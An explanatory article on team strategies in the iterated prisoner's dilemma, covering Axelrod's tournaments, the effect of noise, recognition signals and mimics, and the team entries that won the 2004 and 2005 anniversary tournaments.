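# Team strategies in iterated games: how programs recognise one another and coordinate

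## Iterated dilemmas and reciprocity between pairs

A team strategy is a set of computer programs that play a repeated game, recognise one another, and treat fellow members differently from everyone else. Researchers have studied such teams mostly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which economists, biologists and political scientists use to model cooperation between parties who each have a reason to cheat. The usual explanation of cooperation in that game is reciprocity, which doesn't require teams. A program that reciprocates cooperates with an opponent that has cooperated with it. The best-known example, tit for tat, won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Most later work on teams has kept the payoffs and format of those tournaments.

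### The game and its rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. The game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

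| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the opponent | 0 for you, 5 for the opponent |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the opponent | 1 for you, 1 for the opponent |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the opponent does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 points each per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating throughout.

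In the iterated game, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what has happened so far. If both know which round is the last, the argument for defection still holds. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Since that outcome is fixed, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails when the players don't know which round will be the last. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) models this uncertainty with a weight w, between 0 and 1, which gives the value of each round relative to the one before it.

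An opponent playing grim trigger cooperates until you defect once, then defects forever. Against it, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) to you and steady defection is worth 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation is at least as good when w is at least one half. But against an opponent that always defects, you can do no better than to defect as well. Axelrod concludes that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. Researchers hold tournaments because a strategy's success depends on which opponents it meets.

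A round-robin tournament pairs every program with every other, and the program with the highest total score wins. Outscoring an opponent in a match earns no bonus. Axelrod also paired each entry with a copy of itself and with RANDOM, a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability.

Tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Axelrod prints the full record of its 200-move match against an entry called JOSS, which plays tit for tat except that it defects 10 percent of the time after the opponent cooperates.

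| Moves | Tit for tat | JOSS | Points to tit for tat | Points to JOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | C | C | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 10–23 | alternates, C first | alternates, D first | 35 | 35 |
| 24 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 25 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 26–200 | D | D | 175 | 175 |
| Total | | | 236 | 241 |

On move 6 JOSS makes one of its random defections. Tit for tat defects in return on move 7, while JOSS copies tit for tat's previous move and cooperates. The two programs then take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move. On move 25 JOSS defects at random again, this time on a move when tit for tat is defecting too. Each program now has only defections to copy, so both defect for the remaining 175 moves. Uninterrupted cooperation would have given each program 600 points.

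Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent, because it defects only when the opponent defected on the previous move. Over a whole match, the opponent defects either as often as tit for tat or once more. The extra defection comes on the final move, when tit for tat can no longer respond. With these payoffs, tit for tat finishes level or 5 points behind.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod recruited mainly game theorists for his first tournament, which he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Fourteen programs entered. Each match lasted 200 moves, and he ran the round robin five times to get more stable scores. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a match, ahead of the runner-up's 500. Axelrod found that being "nice", meaning never defecting first (with an allowance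 for the last few moves), separated the high-scoring entries from the low-scoring ones. The top eight were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints and re-analyses the full table of scores, which shows how a program can win a tournament without winning a match. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol, who entered tit for tat.) Tit for tat outscored none of its opponents, while the program that outscored the most, twelve, finished eleventh on points. The nice programs all scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other programs, two of which mattered most.

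DOWNING, one of the two decisive programs, estimates how far its opponent's moves depend on its own and then picks the course with the best expected long-run score. It initially treats its opponent as unresponsive, so it opens with two defections. Tit for tat retaliated immediately and returned to cooperation just as quickly, which raised DOWNING's estimate of its responsiveness. Tit for tat scored 597 points in that match, while FRIEDMAN, which played grim trigger, scored 207 against DOWNING. Against Graaskamp's program, the other decisive one, tit for tat scored 597 and FRIEDMAN 307. Axelrod called such programs kingmakers because they did poorly themselves but determined the ranking of others.

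The second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, plus RANDOM, for a total of 63. All the entrants had read the analysis of the first. Axelrod drew match lengths from a distribution with a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so that the final round was no longer known in advance. Anyone could have entered tit for tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again, as Axelrod reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

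Tit for two tats, a more forgiving variant of tit for tat, defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had calculated that it would have won the first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth in the second. Some entrants had concluded from the report on the first tournament that forgiving programs would be common and worth exploiting. One of their entries, TESTER, never defected twice in a row against an opponent that did not retaliate, so tit for two tats kept cooperating.

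Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, it retaliated at once, it forgave after a single punishment, and its behaviour was clear enough for opponents to adapt to. He similarly advised people in such situations not to envy the other side's score, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. More broadly, he argued that cooperation can arise among self-interested parties with no authority over them, so long as they are likely enough to meet again. He claimed that tit for tat was robust, not that it was best everywhere. As evidence, he re-weighted the second tournament's field in six ways, and tit for tat won five of the resulting tournaments and came second in the other.

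### How the conclusions stand now

The claim that tit for tat is robust has weakened. Amnon Rapoport and his co-authors kept the scores from the first tournament and changed only the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these contests, while the program that had originally come second won 30 percent. Tit for tat loses its main advantage in a final among nice programs because no kingmakers remain.

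Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) re-examined the second tournament more thoroughly in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They recovered the Fortran code of all 63 strategies, got it to compile again, and ran the original functions through Axelrod-Python, a modern tournament library. The code Axelrod used to run the tournament is lost, and his paper lists only four of the five match lengths, so they inferred the fifth from the reported average. Over 25,000 runs of the tournament, tit for tat had the highest average score and came first about 63 percent of the time. Most of the remaining wins, 31 percent of all runs, went to a program by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit for tat but has ways of breaking out of mutual defection, so it might have won in 1980 with different random numbers.

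So the original result holds for the original field. Knight and colleagues then tested larger fields, using 209 further strategies from the library. They tried adding every possible set of one to four of these, and tit for tat won between 61 and 85 percent of the time. It came fourth when they added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin. With all 272 strategies in play, tit for tat finished outside the top sixteen, and the best of the 1980 entries was Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place. Researchers had trained most of the programs above it by automated search instead of writing the rules by hand.

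In a blog post about the work, Knight (2025) attributes tit for tat's success in the tournaments with a few newcomers to Axelrod's field, which suited it unusually well even after a handful of additions. Generalising from that field, he writes, "is a mistake". The cooperation rates support him. Programs in the reconstructed tournament cooperated on 75 percent of moves, against about 63 percent in the field of 272. Many of the 1980 entrants had written their programs with tit for tat in mind.

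Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, objects to using submitted programs at all, because they sample only the strategies people happened to think of. In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), he listed all 22 distinct strategies that a machine with two internal states can follow and played each against all the others. Grim trigger had the highest average score once matches ran past about a dozen rounds, and tit for tat finished far down the ranking. Wolfram's payoffs differ from Axelrod's, so the scores are not comparable. A complete list is also not neutral, because it gives a machine that nobody would enter the same weight as a sensible one. Even so, the result contrasts strikingly with Axelrod's first tournament, where grim trigger, entered as FRIEDMAN, came seventh.

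The part of the 1980 results that still holds is that a program that reciprocates promptly does very well when most of the others reciprocate too. Its success depends as much on which other programs have entered as on its own merits, and anyone who enters several programs at once has some control over the mix.

### Noise

In Axelrod's tournaments, programs always played the move they chose and received an accurate report of the opponent's move. Later tournaments often add noise, a small chance that a move is switched to its opposite, either when it is played or when it is reported to the opponent. Tit for tat does badly under noise, and it does worst against itself.

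If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first answers the retaliation, and they alternate exactly as tit for tat and JOSS did. The alternation lasts until another mistake. A mistaken defection leaves both players defecting, while a mistaken cooperation returns both to cooperation. A mistake during mutual defection restarts the alternation. The rule favours none of these patterns, so over a long match the players spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

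The expected payoff in round n can be calculated exactly from e, the chance that a player carries out a move wrongly. Each player's move in that round descends from an opening cooperation through a chain of copies, with n chances of error. The move is cooperation if the number of errors is even, which has probability (1 + x)/2, where x = (1 − 2e)^n. The two players' moves in any given round come from separate chains with no errors in common, so the probabilities multiply, and the expected payoff is 2.25 + x − x²/4. Without noise, x stays at 1 and the payoff at 3, but any noise makes x shrink towards zero. At an error rate of 1 percent, the expected payoff is about 2.58 in round 50, 2.38 in round 100 and 2.27 in round 200. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the payoff still approaches 2.25.

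*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that tit for tat also does poorly against itself after errors when the players move in turn rather than simultaneously. The damage is milder in tournaments, because tit for tat also meets other opponents, some of which can restore cooperation after an error. When Knight and colleagues added 1 percent noise to the 63 original strategies, overall cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and Borufsen's program, now tenth, finished ahead of tit for tat. They caution that the 1980 entrants were writing for a tournament without errors, and that many would have included some form of error correction had the rules mentioned noise.

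### Beyond the pair

Tit for tat, grim trigger and DOWNING all practise pairwise reciprocity in the broad sense that each chooses its move only from the history of play with its current opponent. Axelrod built this limit into his model. His players can recognise each opponent and remember their own dealings with it, but they know nothing else about it and cannot make binding promises.

A player that uses reputation acts on what an opponent has done to others, so it can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat at their first meeting. Axelrod's rules exclude this because a program receives only the moves of its own match.

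Recognising a group member means treating an opponent according to the group it belongs to, regardless of its own conduct. Axelrod's rules allow this. Players can communicate only through their moves, but two programs by the same author can identify each other by opening with a prearranged sequence that other programs are unlikely to produce. This sequence, a recognition signal, consists of ordinary moves whose meaning was agreed before the match.

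A program playing for its group chooses moves that improve the standing of the group, or of one chosen member, even when those moves lower its own score. A helper that cooperates while its leader defects gives the leader 5 points a round, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The helper gets nothing, and because 2R > T + S, the two together earn 5 points instead of 6. Yet this can decide the winner of a round robin that rewards only the highest single total. DOWNING accidentally had this kind of influence on the 1980 ranking, and the winning team of 2004 used it deliberately.

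Members of a team can cooperate with one another and defect against all outsiders without any member sacrificing its own score for a teammate. They then earn from each other the same 3 points a round that any two nice programs earn without a signal. The signal adds the ability to withhold cooperation from everyone else.

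## The first recognition signals and team programs, 1988 to 2003

The idea of helping whoever carries the right mark comes from biology and is older than any team of programs. In papers of 1963 and 1964, W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour animals that help others even when helping reduces their own number of offspring. A gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of it, a process called kin selection. The gene spreads if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier than average the recipient is to carry the gene. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping them spreads if the recipient gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses.

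Animals that live mostly among relatives can help them without recognising them. Hamilton also considered a gene whose carriers could recognise one another directly. The idea takes its usual name from an example in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. Two carriers need not be otherwise related, because the beard shows that both have the gene. The arrangement breaks down if a mutant grows the beard but helps nobody, because the mutant receives help without giving any and so spreads at the expense of the carriers that do help.

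In a team of programs, the opening signal corresponds to the beard in the green-beard effect, and the rule of treating signallers well corresponds to the help that bearded individuals give each other. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, compared their team to kin selection, in which individuals act altruistically towards those they recognise as relatives.

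The analogy is weaker for a leader and its helpers. Compared with mutual cooperation, the leader gains 2 points a round from the helper's sacrifice and the helper loses 3, so Hamilton's condition fails even if they are identical copies with a relatedness of 1. Natural selection would favour plain cooperation between copies, but an author who enters both programs in a tournament loses nothing if the helper finishes last.

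### Cosa Nostra, 1988

Wolfgang Slany, a computer scientist, entered a team named Cosa Nostra in an iterated prisoner's dilemma contest that Thomas Grechenig organised in 1988. Slany and Kienreich give the date in a footnote to *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and they know of no earlier group strategy. The footnote doesn't include the contest's rules or results, but in it they credit the 1988 entry with inspiring the teams they submitted in 2004 and 2005.

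In the later version of Cosa Nostra, the leader is the Godfather and the helpers are Hitmen. Slany and Kienreich made the Hitman defect by default and cooperate only with an opponent that gave the Godfather's signal. A Hitman that cooperated with everyone would be no use, because any program that could exploit unconditional cooperation would gain as much from it as the Godfather would.

### Robson's secret handshake

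The economist Arthur Robson used recognition signals to examine whether a population can escape from behaviour that is stable but leaves everyone worse off. His paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) concerns games with several evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone plays it, a few mutants playing something else do worse and die out. A population can settle on a stable strategy that gives everyone a lower payoff than another stable strategy would.

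Robson's simplest example is a coordination game. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In a population of B-players, a lone mutant that plays A earns nothing, so B is stable even though everyone would do better if they all played A.

Robson then introduces a mutant that can send a signal without losing any points and looks for the same signal in its opponent. It plays B against players without the signal, earning 1 point as they do, and plays A against other signallers, earning 2. Signallers never do worse than the rest of the population and do better whenever they meet one another, so they take over. Playing A is then stable, since a mutant that gave the signal and played B would earn nothing.

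The same kind of mutant can invade a population of defectors in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It defects against players without the signal, earning 1 point like everyone else, and cooperates with other signallers, earning 3. But a new mutant can give the signal and then defect, earning 5 points from every signaller it meets, so Robson concludes that cooperation reached this way is only temporary. In the repeated game, cooperation can last because players can retaliate, and Robson writes that his argument seems to make the evolution of cooperation there "ultimately inevitable".

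Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens after the mimics arrive. Their players pay to send a signal before each round. Mimics drive out the signallers and bring back defection, but mutants with a different handshake can then invade, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. They found that in the limit as mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In the published version, they claim only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time.

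Wiseman and Yilankaya also simulated populations with more frequent mutations and found that cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did best when players scored much more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection and gained little extra by betraying a cooperator. In some cases, though, a larger reward for betrayal raised the level of cooperation, which surprised them.

### An invasion over 200 rounds

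Robson's players send their signal separately from their moves, so they don't lose points by signalling, as players who signal through their moves do. Axelrod-Python, the library that Knight and colleagues used, includes Handshake, a program based on Robson's paper. Handshake cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. For the rest of the match, it cooperates if its opponent made the same two moves and defects otherwise.

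Sending this signal loses a program few points. A handshake needs at least one defection, and some programs punish a defection more heavily if it comes on the first move. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* makes this point about handshakes that emerged in later evolutionary experiments.

Suppose a few programs like Handshake enter a population in which everyone else always defects, and each match lasts 200 rounds. Two constant defectors score 200 points each. Two signallers each get 3 points in round 1, 1 point in round 2, and 3 points in every remaining round, for a total of 598. A signaller that meets a constant defector gets nothing in round 1 and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 199, while the defector gets 204.

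If signallers make up a share p of the population and programs meet at random, a signaller averages 598p + 199(1 − p) points a match and a defector averages 204p + 200(1 − p). The signaller's advantage is 395p − 1, so signallers do better than defectors once they make up more than 1 in 395 of the population. Robson's signal carries no penalty, so it has no such threshold.

Two signallers are enough to outscore 98 constant defectors in a tournament where each program plays every other once. The signallers would score 20,100 points each, and the defectors 19,808 each. A single signaller would score less than the defectors, because no other program would return its signal.

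Tit for tat can invade the same population without a signal. Two tit-for-tat programs score 600 points each when they play each other, and each scores 199 against a constant defector, so tit for tat gains once it makes up more than 1 in 397 of the population. In a match this long, the one point it loses by cooperating in the first round hardly matters. A signal is more useful in short games, and reciprocity can't work in a one-shot game.

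Signallers do much worse in a population that already cooperates. A signaller defects against tit for tat in round 2 and, because tit for tat has cooperated twice instead of returning the signal, defects for the rest of the match. Tit for tat retaliates from round 3 onwards. The signaller finishes with 206 points and tit for tat with 201, while two tit-for-tat programs score 600 each. Signallers would have to make up 394/791 of the population, just under half, to do as well as tit for tat.

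Slany and Kienreich prove a similar result for groups in general, ignoring the cost of signalling. They compare a group that defects against all outsiders with one that plays a good reciprocating strategy against them. Members of the hostile group score more only if they make up over half of the population.

### How mimics invade

A mimic of Handshake cooperates in round 1 and defects in every round after that. Handshake is a trusting signaller, because it never checks its opponent's moves after the signal. A careful signaller gives the same signal but permanently stops cooperating if a supposed team-mate defects after the signal. The table shows each row program's score against each column program over 200 rounds.

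| | Constant defector | Trusting signaller | Careful signaller | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 200 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| Trusting signaller | 199 | 598 | 598 | 4 |
| Careful signaller | 199 | 598 | 598 | 201 |
| Mimic | 199 | 994 | 206 | 202 |

Against a trusting signaller, the mimic scores 994 points, 4 during the signal and 5 in each of the remaining 198 rounds. The signaller scores only the 4 points from the signal. Two trusting signallers score 598 each when they meet, and two mimics score 202 each. Mimics therefore do better than trusting signallers in any mix of the two, because a mimic scores more against either opponent.

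Once the trusting signallers have gone, signalling no longer brings any benefit. Constant defectors don't make the mimics' opening cooperative move, so they score 2 points more than a mimic would when playing a mimic, and 1 point more when playing a constant defector. They therefore replace the mimics, and the population returns to constant defection. Signallers with a new handshake could then invade, as in Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle.

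Careful signallers can stop this cycle. A mimic gets 5 points from its first betrayal and 1 point a round after that, for a total of 206, while two careful signallers score 598 each. A few mimics in a population of careful signallers therefore do badly. In a population of mimics, careful signallers outscore the mimics once they make up more than 1 in 393. A mimic could delay its betrayal, but careful signallers play grim trigger after the signal, so betraying them raises its score only if few rounds are left. A signaller that switched to tit for tat after the handshake would also limit the mimic to 206 points.

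Raising the signal's cost would do much less to stop mimics, since genuine members would bear that cost too. *Shibboleth*, an agent-based model of signalling mimicry, gives some support to this. In its simulations, recognition of dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than cost did.

Rogers and colleagues built a check of this kind into their tournament teams. When an ordinary member recognises another, it checks whether the other program then cooperates. If the other defects more than noise could explain, the member treats the recognition as mistaken and starts defecting too. The check works because ordinary members are supposed to cooperate with each other, and a mimic has to defect to exploit them.

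### Masters and slaves, 1993

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu described a team with unequal roles in a French article of 1993. They called the leader the "master" and its helpers "slaves". According to Rogers and colleagues, the game had no noise, and players could leave a match at any time and receive 2 points for each remaining round. Leaving therefore gave more points per round than mutual defection and fewer than mutual cooperation.

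The helpers followed a fixed sequence, defecting for the first fifty rounds and then cooperating for the rest of the match. Most programs left early to avoid continued mutual defection. The leader stayed until at least the fiftieth round to test whether its opponent was a helper, and if so defected against it from then on. The helpers scored badly, but the leader consistently won when they were in the tournament.

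In a 200-round match with the other payoffs at their usual values, a leader that always defects against a helper gets 50 points in the first fifty rounds and 750 in the rest, for a total of 800. A program that cooperates in round 1 and then leaves gets 398. By leaving, it gives up the chance to exploit the helper, but it would also lose points by waiting fifty rounds against a program that never stops defecting.

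The helpers could not recognise their leader. They cooperated from round 51 with any program still in the match, so another program could exploit them by waiting. In a 200-round match, waiting would raise a program's average score if more than about one in nine of the opponents that opened with defection were helpers and the rest always defected. The team did well because the other programs had no reason to expect helpers.

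The scheme also depended on the option to leave. In Axelrod's format, where every program plays the whole match, a constant defector would score 800 against one of these helpers, the same as the leader. Grim trigger would score 799, since it would cooperate in the first round and defect afterward. Tit for tat would score only 501, because it would return to cooperation soon after the helper started cooperating. The helpers would therefore put tit for tat at a disadvantage to their leader, but they would give less forgiving programs almost as many points as the leader. In a tournament without an exit, helpers have to identify the leader before they start cooperating, as the Hitmen of Cosa Nostra do.

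### Why helpers cannot detect mimics

A helper that recognises its leader is still more exposed to mimics than an equal member is. Suppose a leader opens with C, D and then always defects, while its helper gives the same signal and then always cooperates. The leader scores 994 points and the helper 4. An outsider that made the same moves as the leader would also score 994. The helper can't treat defection as evidence of a mimic, because the leader is supposed to defect. If the helper retaliated against defection, as a careful signaller does, its leader would score only 206.

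Rogers and colleagues accept this weakness but consider an attack on their helpers very unlikely. An outsider would have to learn the leader's signal, and it plays only one match against each team member. Rogers and colleagues also gave the leader and the helpers separate code words, so that an outsider could not pass as the leader by copying a helper's signal.

Slany and Kienreich call the problem a "takeover" of the Hitman. They first considered making a Hitman stop cooperating as soon as its opponent cooperated outside the agreed exchange of signals, since a real Godfather would never do that. But a program that mostly defected and occasionally cooperated might still match a fixed schedule of signals by chance, at least for a while. So they had the Godfather repeat its signal at varying intervals during the match, with each exchange indicating when the next would come.

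The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points in each exchange, and each repetition makes an outsider less likely to pass by luck. Repetition does not help against an outsider whose author has read the team's code, because that outsider can give every signal at the right time.

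## The 2004 and 2005 tournaments

Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham, working with Paul Darwen and Xin Yao, marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book with new iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in 2004 and 2005. They kept Axelrod's payoffs and round-robin format but added a league with noise and let each researcher enter several programs. According to Rogers and colleagues, the rules explicitly invited multiple entries. Slany and Kienreich add that the call for participation expressly allowed cooperating strategies. Teams won both the standard and the noisy league in both years.

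### The Southampton design

Five computer scientists at the University of Southampton won the 2004 tournament: Nick Jennings, Alex Rogers, Gopal Ramchurn, Raj Dash and Krishnen Vytelingum. Each of their programs opened with a fixed sequence of seven moves, whatever the opponent did. The sequence used an error-correcting code, so team-mates could still recognise it if noise changed one move. Leaders and helpers had different sequences. After these opening moves, each program's behaviour depended on which sequence, if any, it had recognised.

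| Opponent | Leader's moves | Helper's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Helper | Defects | Cooperates |
| Outsider | Cooperates twice, then plays tit for tat | Defects |

The leader cooperates twice with an outsider to try to repair any damage the signal has done. It has a rule for meeting another leader because each program also plays a copy of itself.

In a 200-round match, 193 rounds remain after the signal. In those rounds, a leader earns 965 points from a helper, while an outsider that has stopped cooperating earns 193, so a helper puts its leader about 770 points further ahead of each outsider. A tit-for-tat program in the helper's place would not help the leader win, because it would give the leader and every nice outsider about 600 points each.

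Slany and Kienreich derive the general case, ignoring points lost to signalling. If the leader scores as well against non-members as the best outsider does, each helper puts it T − P points ahead per round, which is 4 points with the usual payoffs. A leader can also win with a lower score against non-members. Suppose it averages B points a round against them and the best outsider averages A. The leader finishes first if its helpers make up more than (A − B)/(T − P + A − B) of the field. A leader that averages a quarter of a point less than the best outsider needs just under 6 percent, or 14 helpers in a field of 223.

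### The 2004 results

In 2004, the same 223 programs played in the standard and noisy leagues. These were the top seven in the standard league.

| Rank | Program | Entrant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Organisers | 100,611 |
| 5 | Omega tit for tat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
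| 6 | ADEPT | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |
| 7 | EMP | Slany and Kienreich | 95,927 |

GRIM, the best outsider, was the organisers' copy of grim trigger. It finished 7 points ahead of Omega tit for tat, but it had played 0.92 percent more games on average. Slany and Kienreich calculate that with the same number of games, Omega tit for tat would have scored about 101,530, enough for fourth place.

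Omega tit for tat adds two counters to tit for tat. The first detects the alternating defections that trap two tit-for-tat players. When the opponent has switched between cooperation and defection three times in a row, the program cooperates twice to break the pattern. The second counter rises when the opponent changes its move or does not match the program's last move, and falls when the opponent cooperates twice running. Once this counter reaches eight, the program treats the opponent as random or exploitative and defects for the rest of the match.

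Rogers and colleagues write that their leader scored 13 percent more than the second-placed competing player in 2004, without naming the league. The figure cannot come from the standard league, where StarSN beat GRIM by 16.3 percent, and most likely refers to the noisy league, the subject of their paper. A University of Southampton press statement (2004) also says the victory came in a noisy environment. The best individual program in the noisy league was Colm O'Riordan's, with Omega tit for tat close behind.

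### How many programs Southampton entered

Grossman (2004), in the Wired report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the number of Southampton programs as 60, and several blogs repeated the figure. Rogers and colleagues write that they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs. Slany and Kienreich, who were competing against them, also counted 112, which makes that number much more credible than 60. The team sizes are less certain. In the book chapter *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006) credit the win to the leader of their largest team, but four teams of 28 would all be the same size.

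In a field of 223, 112 programs is the smallest possible majority. Slany and Kienreich at first found this suspicious but later attributed it to coincidence. They were also unsure whether all 112 had worked as one group.

StarSN's score suggests they hadn't. If matches lasted about 200 rounds, 111 helpers would have given StarSN at least 107,115 points. That would leave fewer than 10,000 points from its other 112 matches, or less than 90 a match. Even constant mutual defection gives each player 200. A team of 28 fits the score much better. Its 27 helpers would have given StarSN about 21,000 points more than they gave each outsider. Without those points, StarSN would have scored about 96,000, level with ADEPT and EMP.

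Jennings told Grossman that the team had entered far too many programs and "would have won with around 20". It might have won the standard league with even fewer. StarSN led GRIM by 16,446 points there, and if each of its 27 helpers added about 770 points to that lead, it would still have finished ahead of GRIM without 21 of them.

Slany and Kienreich attribute GRIM's high ranking to the Southampton programs, which they believe defected against all outsiders. Omega tit for tat loses points against such programs by trying to restore cooperation, which GRIM never does. The scores cast some doubt on this account. An outsider that got 200 points from each of 112 hostile programs and 600 from each of the other 111 would have totalled 89,000, yet GRIM and Omega tit for tat both passed 100,000. The matches may have been longer than 200 rounds, or some of the 112 may have cooperated with outsiders,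 since Rogers and colleagues used two strategies for their helpers.

### Cosa Nostra, the Emperor and an invented student

Slany and Kienreich entered three teams in 2004. One was Cosa Nostra, which had fewer than ten members that year, with ADEPT as its Godfather. Each exchange of signals begins with the Godfather cooperating and a Hitman defecting. The Godfather's next two moves set the length of the cycle, which is 26 moves after two defections, 8 after two cooperations, and 15 or 19 after one of each.

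Against outsiders, ADEPT was supposed to play Omega tit for tat. Although it also had helpers, it scored 4,313 points less than Omega tit for tat did alone. The code that Slany and Kienreich print for the Godfather suggests why. The Godfather cooperates on the first move, and if its opponent cooperates too, it classifies the opponent as a non-Hitman and defects once before changing strategy. That defection ends cooperation with any grim trigger and makes every tit for tat retaliate. With only a few helpers, the Godfather gained less from its team than it lost by defecting against nice outsiders.

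The second team, the Emperor and his clones, relied on its size. Slany and Kienreich submitted 11,110 clones and numbered them because the organisers required every entry to have a different name. They had asked beforehand whether the organisers would admit large groups and had taken an email from Kendall as encouragement. The organisers admitted only the Emperor, listed as EMP, and one clone.

Slany and Kienreich entered the third team under the name of Constantin Ionescu, an invented computer science student in Timișoara, Romania. They sent the email from a free Romanian account and included deliberate typing and grammatical errors. Ionescu's programs, LORD and PEON, used a variant of the Cosa Nostra signals. The email asked the organisers to copy PEON as often as possible, but the organisers entered it only once. Slany and Kienreich had prepared more invented entrants and would have used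 them if they had expected the organisers to reject the clones.

They also estimated the scores with 100 more helpers. They assumed that each helper would give ADEPT 5 points in each of 200 rounds, or 1,000 points, and give outsiders such as StarSN 1 point a round, or 200 points. ADEPT's score would then have risen from 96,291 to 196,291 and StarSN's from 117,057 to 137,057, putting ADEPT 43 percent ahead.

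This leaves out the points lost to signalling. The Godfather exchanges signals every 17 moves on average and loses about 7 points each time, or some 80 points a match. With these losses included, ADEPT would have scored about 188,000, still 37 percent more than StarSN. Slany and Kienreich mistakenly write that ADEPT would have won by 800 percent with 10,000 more helpers. The scores in their table, 10,096,291 and 2,117,057, give a margin of 377 percent.

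They also conjectured that their teams were far more efficient than Southampton's. This assumes that StarSN had more than 100 helper programs. If it had 27, the two designs are about equally efficient, since another 27 Hitmen would have raised ADEPT to about 121,000 points and StarSN to about 122,500.

### The 2005 results

The organisers limited each entrant to 20 programs in 2005. Cosa Nostra won the standard league of 192 programs. Members of three different teams finished in the top four, and Ionescu's LORD came fifth. Slany and Kienreich write that their winning Godfather had 20 Hitmen, one more than the limit allowed. In the noisy league it had 19. The organisers also ran a league that allowed only one program per entrant, to keep teams out.

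*An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) describes in detail the noisy league, in which Au competed. The league had 165 programs, with 157 from 36 entrants and eight from the organisers. Noise altered 10 percent of moves. The organisers ran the round robin five times, with 200 rounds in each match. Most entrants did not use the chance to form a team, and 29 submitted only one program. Four submitted the maximum of 20. Three of these (Vytelingum of Southampton, Jia-wei Li and Kienreich) each entered one leader with 19 helpers. Au was the fourth, but his programs didn't signal to one another.

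Southampton won again. Its leader, BWIN, averaged 433.8 points a match, about 5 percent more than Li's leader, IMM01, which averaged 414.1. Rogers and colleagues credit their success to a stronger error-correcting code and write that the other teams did poorly under noise. Cosa Nostra did do poorly, with its Godfather finishing outside the top 25, but Li's team came second.

### The best program without a team

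One of Au's programs, DBSz, came third with 408.0 points. It was the best of nine versions of the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which Au and Nau designed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones (*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, 2006). Six more versions finished in the top ten, and the other two in the top 25. Tit for tat came 33rd.

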